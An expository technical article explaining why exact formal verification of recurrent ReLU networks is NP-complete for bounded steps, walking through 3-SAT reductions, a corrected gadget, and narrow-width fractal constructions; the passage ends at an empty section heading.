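# The computational complexity of exactly verifying recurrent neural networks, and the branching cost of mixed-integer solvers

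## What does it mean to verify a recurrent network exactly?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time. At each time step it applies the same weights to the current input and to a vector carried over from the previous step, so its behaviour depends on all the inputs so far. Such networks translate text, forecast prices and steer machines. Formal verification means trying to prove mathematically that a system never does some specified bad thing on any input it could receive, not just on a test sample. For a recurrent network, an exact proof of this kind can take a great deal of computation, and the amount depends above all on how many time steps the proof has to cover.

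### The network and its reachable set

The networks in question use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is the function ReLU(s) = max(0, s). A recurrent layer built on it computes

h_t = ReLU(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t-1) + b)

where x_t is the input vector at step t, W_x and W_h are weight matrices that stay the same at every step, b is a constant vector, and the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. The vector h_t is the hidden state, the only thing the network carries forward. A further layer usually turns h_t into an output. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, defines recurrent networks in this way. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, use the same update without the constant b and start it from h_0 = 0.

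The input at each step can be any point in a set X, and the starting state can be any point in a set H_0. Linear inequalities define both sets, and each set is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. The reachable set R_0 is H_0, and R_t is the set of all values of ReLU(W_x x + W_h h + b) with x in X and h in R_(t-1). R_T is the set of all states the network can be in after T steps. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) uses the same recursion to define the reachable states of a whole system, made up of the network and its environment.

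The verification query is whether R_T intersects a forbidden region, which is also defined by linear inequalities. It does if some permitted starting state and some permitted sequence x_1, ..., x_T lead to a point in that region. For a single pass through an ordinary feed-forward network, Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, define the question as whether the network computes a valid output for some valid input. "Valid" here means only that the stated inequalities hold, so a disastrous output can be valid. Often the concern is any step up to T, not only the last. This changes little, since the query can be repeated for each t = 0, 1, ..., T. The largest step covered, T, is the time bound.

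### What counts as an answer

An engineer wants to know whether every run is safe, while the query above is whether some run is unsafe. The two questions always have opposite answers, so a procedure that correctly answers one also answers the other. In practice, tools work on the second question. In the field's annual contest, a specification file defines what a counterexample would look like, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the definition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

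The two forms differ in what it takes to convince someone else. A bad run can be proved to exist by giving its starting state and inputs, which anyone can replay, but no single run is enough to prove that all runs are safe.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the standard terms for a verifier that may return "true", "false" or "unknown". The verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues point out that a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" when it finds none is complete, but its "true" answers are unreliable. Exact verification requires both soundness and completeness, so that given enough time, the procedure answers yes or no, and the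 answer is correct. A sound but incomplete method gives correct proofs but may fail to find one for a safe network. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, attributes such "don't know" results to bounds that are too loose.

Exact verification here means exact for a network computed in real arithmetic. A deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where even the order of additions can change the result. In double precision with rounding downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the two large terms are cancelled first. Szász and colleagues exploit this to build networks whose deployed behaviour differs from what a sound verifier has certified. Numerical error also makes it harder to judge counterexamples in the competition. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues let a counterexample overrule another tool's safety proof only if it met the specification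 with no numerical tolerance in a fixed reference environment. They concede that borderline cases still depend on the details of execution. The complexity results below apply to the real-number network with rational weights and don't account for these floating-point differences.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Hosseini and colleagues use a toy network that makes a good running example. At each step two inputs arrive, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [0, 1] and chosen afresh every time. A first layer without memory computes

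y1 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

and a single recurrent unit accumulates the difference:

z_t = ReLU(y1 − y2 + z_(t-1)), with z_0 = 0.

The property is that z_T is at most 2. The forbidden region is therefore everything above 2.

Since x1 and x2 are never negative, y2 = x1 + x2. If x2 ≥ x1, then y1 = x2 − x1, and y1 − y2 = −2·x1. If x2 < x1, then y1 = 0, and y1 − y2 = −(x1 + x2). Neither expression can be positive, so no input can increase z. Since z_0 = 0, the first step takes the ReLU of a number that is zero or less, which gives 0, and every later step does the same. The reachable set of z is therefore the single point 0 after any number of steps, and the property holds for every T by a wide margin.

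The argument works because y1 and y2 come from the same pair of inputs. When y1 is large, x2 is large, so y2 is at least as large. A method that keeps a separate range for each quantity, as the simplest form of bound propagation does, loses that link and cannot show that z stays at 0.

### Phases, and the linear program inside the query

The hand proof split on the sign of x2 − x1, and exact verification in general works by making splits like this. A ReLU has two linear pieces, and its phase is the piece it is on. It is active when its input is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative and its output is zero. At exactly zero the two pieces agree, so either label will do. An activation pattern lists the phase of every ReLU at every time step. A layer with n units run for T steps has nT phases, so it has at most 2^(nT) patterns.

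Suppose somebody reveals the whole pattern in advance. Write D_t for the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit active at step t and a 0 for each inactive one. The ReLU then disappears from the formula, and

h_t = D_t (W_x x_t + W_h h_(t-1) + b).

Substituting one step into the next gives, for T = 2,

h_2 = D_2 W_x x_2 + D_2 W_h D_1 W_x x_1 + D_2 W_h D_1 W_h h_0 + D_2 W_h D_1 b + D_2 b.

This is an affine function of the starting state and the inputs, that is, constant matrices times the unknowns plus a constant vector. More steps make the matrix products longer, but the function stays affine. The pattern also requires the input of every active unit to be at least zero and the input of every inactive unit to be at most zero. Those inputs are affine functions of the same unknowns, so these conditions are linear inequalities. The permitted sets and the forbidden region are linear by assumption,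 so the remaining problem is to decide whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution. This is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Bollig states the corresponding theorem for networks whose only activation is the identity function.

One activation pattern in the toy network has all three units active at each of the first three steps. Then z_3 equals −2 times the sum of the three x1 values. The conditions require x2 ≥ x1 at each step and a running total that never falls below zero, which forces every x1 to be 0. The linear program has six unknowns and a maximum z_3 of 0, which is below 2, so this pattern contains no violation. With three ReLUs per step, there are 8^3 = 512 patterns at T = 3 and more than a billion at T = 10.

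An exact verifier has to rule out a violation in every combination of ReLU phases, or find a combination that contains one. It doesn't have to check the combinations one at a time, and many ReLUs have only one possible phase. If the known bounds on a ReLU's input place it entirely on one side of zero, the phase is fixed and the unit is stable. If the bounds straddle zero, the unit is unstable. In the toy network, x1 + x2 lies in [0, 2], so the unit y2 is always active, and Hosseini and colleagues replace it with plain addition before they call a solver. The difference x2 − x1 lies in [−1, 1], and the unit that takes it as input does switch between phases.

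The hand proof shows that the input to the recurrent unit z is never positive. But the bounds y1 in [0, 1] and y2 in [0, 2] only place that input in [−2, 1] at the first step, so a solver using those bounds alone must treat z as unstable. Whether a unit counts as unstable therefore depends partly on the network and partly on how good the bounds are. At T = 10, proving that y2 is stable cuts the billion phase patterns to 4^10, about a million, and proving that z is stable as well cuts them to 2^10 = 1,024. All 1,024 can occur, because the inputs can put x2 above or below x1 at every step. The hand proof avoids enumerating them by using the fact that each step starts from the same z as the one before. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) identifies the number of unstable neurons as the quantity that governs complete solvers in practice. Most such solvers search over phases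 in some form, for instance by giving each unstable ReLU a 0-or-1 variable in a mixed-integer program.

### Fresh inputs, or only a starting state

The toy network takes two new numbers at every step, so a run of T steps has 2T unknowns. Bournez and colleagues study recurrent networks that take no input after they start. Such a network follows the rule x_(k+1) = N(x_k), where N is a feed-forward ReLU network, possibly with many layers, applied repeatedly to its own output. Only x_0 is free, and it determines every later state, so the number of unknowns in the query does not grow with T.

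A recurrent network without inputs is a special case of one with inputs, in which W_x is zero and the starting state can vary over a range. Any proof that networks without inputs are hard to verify therefore also applies to networks with inputs. A hardness proof for networks with inputs may not apply to those without, because the difficulty may come from choosing an endless stream of inputs. A network without inputs could store all T inputs in its starting state and use them one by one, but its state would have to grow with T.

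Verification problems for controllers may or may not involve a free choice of input at each step. In the systems of Akintunde and colleagues, the network observes an environment and acts on it, and the environment responds by a fixed rule. The network receives an input at every step, but these inputs all follow from the environment's initial state, so the network and environment together behave like a system that evolves without further input. Hosseini and colleagues allow several possible responses from the environment, which restores the free choice at each step.

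### The scale of difficulty

Complexity theory measures how the work needed to answer a yes-or-no question grows with the question's written length. For verification, the written question includes the network's weights, the permitted and forbidden regions, and the time bound.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning time at most a fixed power of the input's length. Linear programming is in P. NP is the class of problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, such as a bad run that can be replayed. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists, and the known algorithms take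 exponential time on the worst instances. coNP is the class in which every no answer has a short certificate. Deciding whether every run is safe is in coNP whenever deciding whether some run is unsafe is in NP. For feed-forward ReLU networks, Bollig gives the existential form as NP-complete and its negation as coNP-complete.

NEXP is defined like NP, but it allows exponential rather than polynomial time and certificate length. It is provably larger than NP, so a NEXP-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. RE is a larger class still. It contains the problems for which some program eventually confirms every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. For example, a program can simulate a network from a known starting state and stop if the network enters the forbidden region. The hardest problems in RE, called RE-complete, are undecidable, which means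 that no algorithm, however slow, always stops with the right answer. The best known of them is determining whether a given computer program ever halts.

How the time bound T is written matters a great deal for recurrent networks. In unary, a number is a row of strokes, so a bound of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols. In binary, it takes ten digits, and a bound of a million takes twenty. Simulating T steps of a network with small fixed-size numbers takes the same work either way, but the number of steps is proportional to the length of the question when T is in unary and exponential in that length when T is in binary. Bournez and colleagues therefore define the bounded query for both encodings and treat the query with no time bound as a separate problem.

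## Why is the problem NP-complete for a fixed number of steps?

Deciding whether some run of a recurrent ReLU network reaches the forbidden region at step T is NP-complete when T is fixed or written in unary. Proving this requires showing that the problem is in NP and that it is NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the solver of the same name, claimed both results for feed-forward ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange did not doubt the claim, but they found and repaired an error in each proof. Their *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extended the proof of membership in NP to every piecewise-linear activation function. The feed-forward proof comes first because the recurrent case follows from it in a few lines.

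### The certificate is an activation pattern

The certificate for a feed-forward network with k ReLUs is its activation pattern, a list of k bits. Once the pattern is fixed, the query is a linear program, as the previous section showed. Giving each ReLU its own output variable r, instead of substituting one layer into the next, keeps that program short. If s is the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, a bit of 1 adds the conditions s ≥ 0 and r = s, and a bit of 0 adds s ≤ 0 and r = 0. The program's length is then proportional to the length of the original query, so solving it takes polynomial time.

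A wrong pattern cannot produce a false yes, because every r equals ReLU(s) in any solution of the program, so the input values in that solution lead to a forbidden output. Conversely, a bad input puts every ReLU in one phase or the other, and the values computed from that input solve the program for those phases. The network therefore has a bad input exactly when at least one of the 2^k programs has a solution.

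Textbooks describe such a procedure as guessing the pattern and then checking it. A real computer cannot reliably guess the right pattern, so the obvious substitute is to try the patterns one by one.

Sälzer and Lange extend the same idea beyond ReLUs to any activation function with several linear pieces by having the certificate record which piece each neuron is on. If the forbidden region consists of several separate pieces, the certificate also records which one the output falls in. This works only if the pieces are linear. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that an exact verification algorithm for networks with curved activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, exists if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about real-number arithmetic with the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked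 in the 1950s whether such a decision algorithm exists, and the question is still open.

### Why the size of the numbers needs care

Katz and colleagues used a different certificate, the bad input itself, which anyone can check by running the network on it. But a certificate for NP must be short, and an input is a list of real numbers. A real number between 0 and 1 can have infinitely many digits, and even a rational one can have a huge numerator and denominator. Katz and colleagues did not explain why an unsafe network should have a bad input with a short description.

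If a bad input exists, there is one whose length in bits is polynomial in the size of the problem. Once the activation pattern is known, the bad inputs are the solutions of a linear program with rational coefficients. If such a program has a solution, it has one that can be found by turning some of the inequalities into equations and solving them. The numbers in that solution are ratios of determinants, and the length of a determinant grows only polynomially with the length of the matrix. Sälzer and Lange obtain the bound this way, using a standard theorem about linear programs. A bad input can therefore serve as a certificate, but the proof must first fix the activation pattern to bound the input's length.

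The replay must also run in polynomial time. Bournez and colleagues carry it out for recurrent networks with exact fractions. A network that halves its state at every step turns 1 into 1/2^T after T steps, which takes about T binary digits to write. That length is polynomial in the input size when T is given in unary. Each step adds only a limited number of digits because the network multiplies its state only by constants. If it could multiply the state by itself, the number of digits could double at every step, and T steps could produce numbers with 2^T digits.

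### Turning a logical formula into a network

The hardness half starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange work through an example with four variables and three clauses:

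(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D)

The network has one input per variable, here a, b, c and d, with 1 for true and 0 for false. We assume for now that inputs can take only these two values. Three small building blocks, called gadgets, make up the rest of the network.

The negation gadget computes 1 − a, which swaps 0 and 1. The clause gadget takes three literals l1, l2 and l3 and computes

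1 − ReLU(1 − l1 − l2 − l3).

If all three literals are 0, the clause gadget outputs 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so the gadget outputs exactly 1. The conjunction gadget adds the clause gadgets' outputs to give the network's output y. With three clauses, y = 3 exactly when all three are true, so the query is whether some input gives y = 3.

The table follows one satisfying and one failing assignment through the network.

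| Clause | Literals for A = B = C = 1, D = 0 | Gadget output | Literals for A = C = 1, B = D = 0 | Gadget output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B or C | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| not A or B or not C | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| not B or C or D | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Output y | | 3 | | 2 |

The ReLU in the clause gadget stops a clause with several true literals from making up for a false clause. Without it, the failing assignment in the table would score 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, while the assignment with only A true, which satisfies the formula, would score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The total would therefore not show whether an assignment satisfies the formula.

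Writing down the network takes time proportional to the length of the 3-SAT formula, so a fast exact verifier would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT and therefore for every problem in NP.

### The flaw: inputs between 0 and 1

Linear inequalities can't restrict real inputs to 0 and 1, because any linear inequality that allows both values also allows everything in between. As it stands, the construction fails when every input is 1/2. Each literal is then 1/2 whether or not it is negated, each clause sums to 3/2, and each clause gadget outputs 1. The network therefore reaches its target for every formula, including unsatisfiable ones.

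Katz and colleagues saw the problem and attached a further gadget to each input x. For a very small number ε, it computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

and they required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that this holds only when x is within ε of 0 or of 1. Sälzer and Lange refuted the claim with x = 2ε, where both ReLUs are inactive and the gadget outputs 0, a permitted value. In fact the output lies between 0 and ε for every x in [0, 1], so the requirement excludes nothing. The all-1/2 input passes too, and the published construction therefore turned every formula into a query with the answer yes.

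Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2.

The two ReLUs together give the distance from x to 1/2. Subtracting 1/2 from that distance gives 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. If the query requires this gadget to output 0 for every input, and y to equal the number of clauses, only 0/1 assignments that satisfy every clause can pass. Katz and colleagues corrected the hardness half of the proof slightly differently in a later journal version, but according to Sälzer and Lange, that version still has the gap in the membership half.

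### How little the hardness needs

The corrected construction uses a small, fixed number of layers. Sälzer and Lange cut it down to one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with v variables and m clauses, the inputs range over [0, 1] and the output is

y = (sum over variables of ReLU(1/2 − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − 1/2)) − (sum over clauses of ReLU(1 − L_j))

where L_j is the sum of the three literals in clause j. The variable terms add up to at most v/2, and they reach v/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. Each clause term is a penalty that disappears once the clause is true. So y can reach v/2 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The example formula needs 2·4 + 3 = 11 ReLUs, and the target is 2. The satisfying assignment in the table gives 2, the failing one gives 1, and setting every input to 1/2 gives 0.

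The hardness does not come from demanding an exact value, which rounding errors would blur in any deployed network. Suppose that no assignment satisfies the formula and that each clause has three different variables. For any input, rounding each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1 makes some clause false. If rounding moved that clause's three inputs by a total of D, its literals summed to at most D before rounding, so its penalty was at least 1 − D. The same three inputs also fell short of their full contribution to the variable terms by a total of D. Together, the penalty and the shortfall lower y by at least 1, so y never exceeds v/2 − 1. The forbidden region can therefore be everything with y ≥ v/2 − 1/2, which leaves a margin of 1/2 on either side, and the query is as hard as before. Isac and colleagues cite a more general result, that deciding whether a network's output can reach a threshold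 is still NP-complete when the answer may be off by a small tolerance.

The problem remains hard without the particular weights used in the construction, −1, 0, 1/2 and 1, which trained networks may never contain in combination. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for networks whose weights and constants are all −p, 0 or q, for any positive fractions p and q. Two values, −p and p, are enough if the input conditions may link several inputs, for instance by requiring one to be the negative of another. Nearly every trained network has weights of both signs, so restricting the allowed weights is unlikely to give a class of networks that is both easy to verify and useful. But a class that contains hard networks can also contain many easy ones, and a given trained network may well be one of them.

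In another variant, Sälzer and Lange remove the ReLUs from the clause gadgets, which leaves each clause as a plain sum of literals. They require each sum to be at least 1, so the clauses become linear inequalities that a linear program can handle easily. ReLUs remain only in the gadgets that force each input to be 0 or 1, yet the problem is still NP-hard, so the difficulty comes entirely from these either-or choices.

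A network with k ReLUs requires solving at most 2^k linear programs, so verification takes polynomial time if k stays below a fixed limit while the rest of the network grows. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the number of ReLUs is the parameter that makes verification hard.

The number of inputs also matters, at least for shallow networks. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer whose running time is polynomial in the number of neurons when the input dimension is fixed. Each hidden neuron switches phase along a flat boundary in the input space, and the network is affine in each region between the boundaries. With two inputs and 100 neurons, the boundaries are 100 lines, which divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so at most 5,051 of the 2^100 phase patterns can occur. The algorithm lists these patterns and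 solves linear programs for each. Its running time is exponential in the number of inputs, which is consistent with the 3-SAT construction, since that construction needs a new input for every variable. The argument also requires a single hidden layer, because the boundaries bend in deeper networks.

### From feed-forward to recurrent networks

The one-layer construction fits inside a single step of a recurrent layer. W_h is set to zero, so the previous state has no effect, and the hidden state h_1 holds the 2v + m ReLUs. The permitted inputs form the box [0, 1]^v. A state is forbidden if its variable units minus its clause units add up to at least v/2, which is one linear inequality on h_1. The query is therefore NP-hard at T = 1. It is also NP-hard at any larger fixed T, because with W_h at zero the state at step T depends only on x_T. The query remains NP-hard at T = 1 for a recurrent network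 without inputs, because the starting state can hold the v values and W_h can replace W_x.

The problem is in NP because the T-step run can be unrolled into one feed-forward network with T copies of the layer, where copy t takes the output of copy t − 1 and the input x_t. With n units in the layer, the certificate is nT bits long, and the linear program has one variable for each unit at each step. If a violation at any step up to T counts, the certificate also gives the step where it happens.

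The unrolled network is about T times as large as the original. Its size is polynomial in the size of the input if T is written in unary, but can be exponential if T is written in binary, and then unrolling no longer shows that the problem is in NP.

All the difficulty in this hardness proof comes from one wide step, so the proof doesn't show that a small network becomes hard to verify as T grows. Bournez and colleagues prove that this does happen, and that a width of four is enough.

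### Proving safety is coNP-complete

An engineer wants to know whether every run is safe. This question is the negation of the query above, so it is coNP-complete, as Sälzer and Lange point out.

An unsafe network always has a short certificate showing that it is unsafe. If every safe network had a short certificate of safety, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any proof system. Particular networks can still be easy to verify, like the toy network in the previous section, which has a short hand proof.

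### What NP-completeness leaves open

NP-completeness does not prove that exact verification takes exponential time. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but the worst-case time could still grow more slowly than an exponential, for example as 2^√k.

An exponential lower bound needs a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. It states that 3-SAT with v variables takes at least 2^(cv) time in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. It also implies a lower bound of the same form for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to v. The construction above turns those formulas into networks with a number of ReLUs proportional to v, so under the hypothesis, the worst-case time to verify a network with k ReLUs is also exponential in k. Trying every pattern takes 2^k linear programs. If the hypothesis holds, a better algorithm could reduce the constant in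 the exponent, but its worst-case time would still be exponential in k.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case over an infinite family of networks, and it does not determine how long any one network takes to verify. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 feed-forward networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and so about 10^90 conceivable activation patterns. The solver proved, for all 42 networks tested, that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This took 52,080 case splits in total, or about 1,240 per network. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 22, far fewer than the 300 ReLUs, so the solver did not have to split on most of them.

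Other properties of the same networks were much harder to verify. One concerned the score given to "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The solver needed 1.5 million splits and about 110 hours to finish 41 networks for this property, and it timed out on the other four. It also timed out on the single network tested for a property that covered a very large range of inputs.

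## Does keeping the network small make the problem easy?

The hardness proof of Sälzer and Lange relies on one wide layer that has to grow with the formula, so limiting a network's width (the number of neurons in each hidden layer) might make verification easy. Unrolling a recurrent network with a small hidden state over many steps gives a narrow but very deep network, meaning one with many hidden layers. For recurrent networks, the question is therefore whether many steps can replace many neurons.

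*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks of width 4 with a single input between 0 and 1. The proof reduces 3-SAT to verification by storing the whole truth assignment in that one input and checking the clauses one after another.

### A truth assignment as one number

The code for an assignment is a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each true variable and 3 for each false one. If A is true, B false and C true, the digits are 1, 3, 1 and the code is

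1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64.

Multiplying by 4 moves the leading digit in front of the point, where it can be subtracted. 4 · 29/64 = 1 + 13/16, so the first digit is 1. Then 4 · 13/16 = 3 + 1/4, so the second is 3, and 4 · 1/4 = 1, so the last is 1.

A ReLU network can't compute the leading digit of every real number, because the digit jumps from one value to the next and a ReLU network computes a continuous function. But it only needs the right answer on valid codes. A code that starts with 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and a code that starts with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. No code lies between 1/2 and 3/4, so the network's answer can rise gradually from 1 to 3 there. The function

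lead(x) = 3 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(8x − 4))

equals 1 up to x = 1/2, rises in a straight line to 3 at x = 3/4, and stays at 3. The rest of the code is then ReLU(4x − lead(x)).

Ordinary binary digits leave no such gap, because the n-digit codes 0.011...1 and 0.100...0 start with different digits but differ by only 2^(−n). A function that outputs the first digit therefore needs a slope of at least 2^n, so no single network works for every n. In base 4 with the digits 1 and 3, a slope of 8 is enough for codes of any length. The encoding follows *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* by Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, who adapted it from 1990s work on simulating computers with recurrent networks.

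The formula for lead(x) also shows how depth can replace width. The same function can be written as 1 + ReLU(8x − 4) − ReLU(8x − 6), which takes two neurons side by side. The nested version computes it with one neuron in each of two successive layers, while a second neuron in each layer passes x on unchanged, since ReLU(x) = x when x is not negative. Bournez and colleagues show that a network of width 2 can compute any chain of nested minimums and maximums of linear expressions this way, with at most one layer per expression.

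### Checking the clauses in sequence

The network keeps two numbers, the code x and a flag p that starts at 0. At the start of each clause, it replaces p with 3/4 + p/4. For each of the n variables in order, it then extracts the leading digit a of x. If that value makes a literal in the clause true and p is still at least 3/4, it subtracts 3/4 from p. It then moves the digit to the back of the code by replacing x with ReLU(4x − a) + a/4^n. After all n variables, x is back at its original value for the next clause.

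The table shows this for the first two clauses of the earlier example, (A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C), with the code 29/64.

| Step | Leading digit | Literal in the clause | x afterwards | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 29/64 | 0 |
| Open clause 1 | | | 29/64 | 3/4 |
| Variable A | 1 | A, true | 53/64 | 0 |
| Variable B | 3 | B, false | 23/64 | 0 |
| Variable C | 1 | C, true | 29/64 | 0 |
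| Open clause 2 | | | 29/64 | 3/4 |
| Variable A | 1 | not A, false | 53/64 | 3/4 |
| Variable B | 3 | B, false | 23/64 | 3/4 |
| Variable C | 1 | not C, false | 29/64 | 3/4 |

The assignment violates the second clause, and the output is 3/4. Making all three variables true, which has the code 21/64, satisfies both clauses and produces 0. Later clauses can't erase a violation. If the assignment satisfied a third clause, p would go from 3/4 to 15/16 and then to 3/16, which is 0.03 in base 4. The final p has one base-4 digit for each clause, 0 if satisfied and 3 if violated, so p is 0 exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

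Gaps also make the conditional subtraction possible, even though a continuous function cannot execute an "if" statement exactly everywhere. Let e be 1 if the literal is true and 0 otherwise. The network computes e/2 + p/16, which lies in [0, 1/16] if e = 0, in [1/2, 33/64] if e = 1 and the flag is already cleared, and in [35/64, 9/16] if e = 1 and the flag is still up. A piecewise-linear function can follow a different line on each of these intervals and move from one line to the next in the gaps.

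Two neurons hold x and p and a third computes the intermediate values, so width 3 is enough on valid codes. For n variables and m clauses, the depth grows in proportion to mn. The narrow network therefore has more ReLUs in total than the wide one, except on the smallest formulas. Limiting the width doesn't limit the number of ReLUs, which Sälzer and Lange identified as the parameter that makes verification hard.

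### Inputs that are not valid codes

A verifier has to consider every x in [0, 1], but only 2^n of those numbers are valid codes. On the others, the network described so far can output 0 even when no assignment satisfies the formula. For example, the unsatisfiable formula "A and not A" has two one-literal clauses, and its valid codes are 1/4 and 3/4. The input 7/16 has two base-4 digits, 1 and 3, instead of one. In the first clause the leading digit is 1, so A is true and the flag drops to 0. Moving that digit to the back changes x to 4 · 7/16 − 1 + 1/4 = 1, and lead(1) = 3. The surplus digit has therefore changed A to false for the second clause, so "not A" is true and the flag drops to 0 again.

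Linear inequalities can't restrict x to valid codes, just as they couldn't restrict the wide network's inputs to 0 and 1. The network also can't round every input to a valid code. As Bournez and colleagues explain in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, a continuous function on [0, 1] that takes two different values also takes every value between them, so one that outputs only valid codes must be constant.

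*Fractal Gadgets* therefore adds a detector for invalid inputs. In its ideal form, the detector repeats the function

F(x) = 4x − 1 on [1/4, 1/2), 4x − 3 on [3/4, 1], and 1 everywhere else.

F removes a leading digit of 1 or 3 and sends every number with a leading 0 or 2 to 1. Since F(1) = 1, a number that reaches 1 stays there. After n applications the result is 0 exactly when x is a valid code of length n. The code 29/64 goes to 13/16, then 1/4, then 0, while the invalid input 5/8 goes to 1 on the first application. For the formula "A and not A", where n = 1, the input 7/16 goes to 3/4, which is not 0, so the detector rejects it. Each further application replaces every zero with two zeros closer together, which produces a fractal pattern. Because the detector reuses the same function, it needs only two neurons per layer to recognise 2^n points.

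F jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1/4 and at x = 3/4, so a ReLU network cannot compute it. Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep slope over an interval of length ε just below it. Every valid code still gives 0, but so do some invalid inputs. For example, when n = 2, one application maps 1/4 − ε/4 to 1/4, and the next maps 1/4 to 0. These invalid inputs all lie within ε of a valid code with at most n digits.

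A further stage repairs these inputs. It extracts n digits from x, drops any surplus, and builds a new number from them, with a 1 in place of any missing digit. For example, the input 1/4 − ε/4 becomes 5/16, the two-digit code for "true, true". The clause check then runs on the rebuilt number while a fourth neuron carries the detector's value, and the network outputs the number of violated clauses plus that value. The output is exactly 0 for some input if the formula is satisfiable, and at least 1/2 everywhere on [0, 1] if it isn't.

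The proof of that margin depends on a very small ε because the later layers magnify small deviations. Bournez and colleagues bound the magnification by 4^(2mn) in the clause check and by 4^(m² + 1) in the stage that counts violated clauses. Their argument for the clause check contains a small error. It allows a factor of 16 per variable processed, but the flag can change 32 times as fast as x. Tracking x and p separately gives a total below 11 · 4^(mn), which is within the claimed bound whenever mn is at least 2, so the conclusion still holds.

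The reduction sets ε to 4^(−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)). For 20 variables and 85 clauses, ε is 2^(−21,504), which takes about 21,500 binary digits to write down. The number of digits is polynomial in the length of the formula, as the reduction requires. But double precision can't represent this ε, because its smallest positive number is 2^(−1074). The 53 significant bits of a double-precision number can also hold the codes of at most 26 variables. The wide construction avoids these problems because it uses only the weights −1, 0, 1/2 and 1.

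The problem is hard with a single input only if the numbers can grow in length. In any fixed number format, the input has a fixed number of possible values, so running the network on all of them takes time proportional to the network's size. This is impractical in double precision, where it could take up to 2^64 runs, but it shows that the theorem is about exact arithmetic.

### Results by width

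*Fractal Gadgets* covers two versions of the question, one limited to valid codes and one that allows every input in [0, 1].

| Width | Valid codes only | All inputs in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| 2 | Open | Open |
| 3 | NP-complete | Open |
| 4 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete |

At width 1, each layer computes ReLU(ah + b) from a single number h. This function is monotone, and so is any composition of such functions. A network with L layers therefore has at most 2L + 2 linear pieces, and an algorithm can list them all.

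This algorithm fails at width 2 because the detector alone has 2^n separate zeros and so at least that many pieces. That doesn't prove the problem is hard, since a better algorithm might not need to list the pieces. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that the problem is NP-hard at width 2. At width 3, the construction for all inputs has no neuron left to carry the detector's value. They considered saving a neuron by using that value as the starting flag, but this gives wrong answers for some inputs on the steep slopes.

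The width-3 network's zeros among the valid codes correspond one-to-one to the formula's satisfying assignments. Counting these zeros is therefore #P-complete, as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. Deciding whether more than half of the valid codes are zeros is complete for PP, the class for majority questions of this kind. Neither result extends to all real inputs, because the repair stage sends many inputs to the same code. The results therefore don't directly establish how hard it is to compute the fraction of [0, 1] on which a network fails.

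### Repeating the same weights

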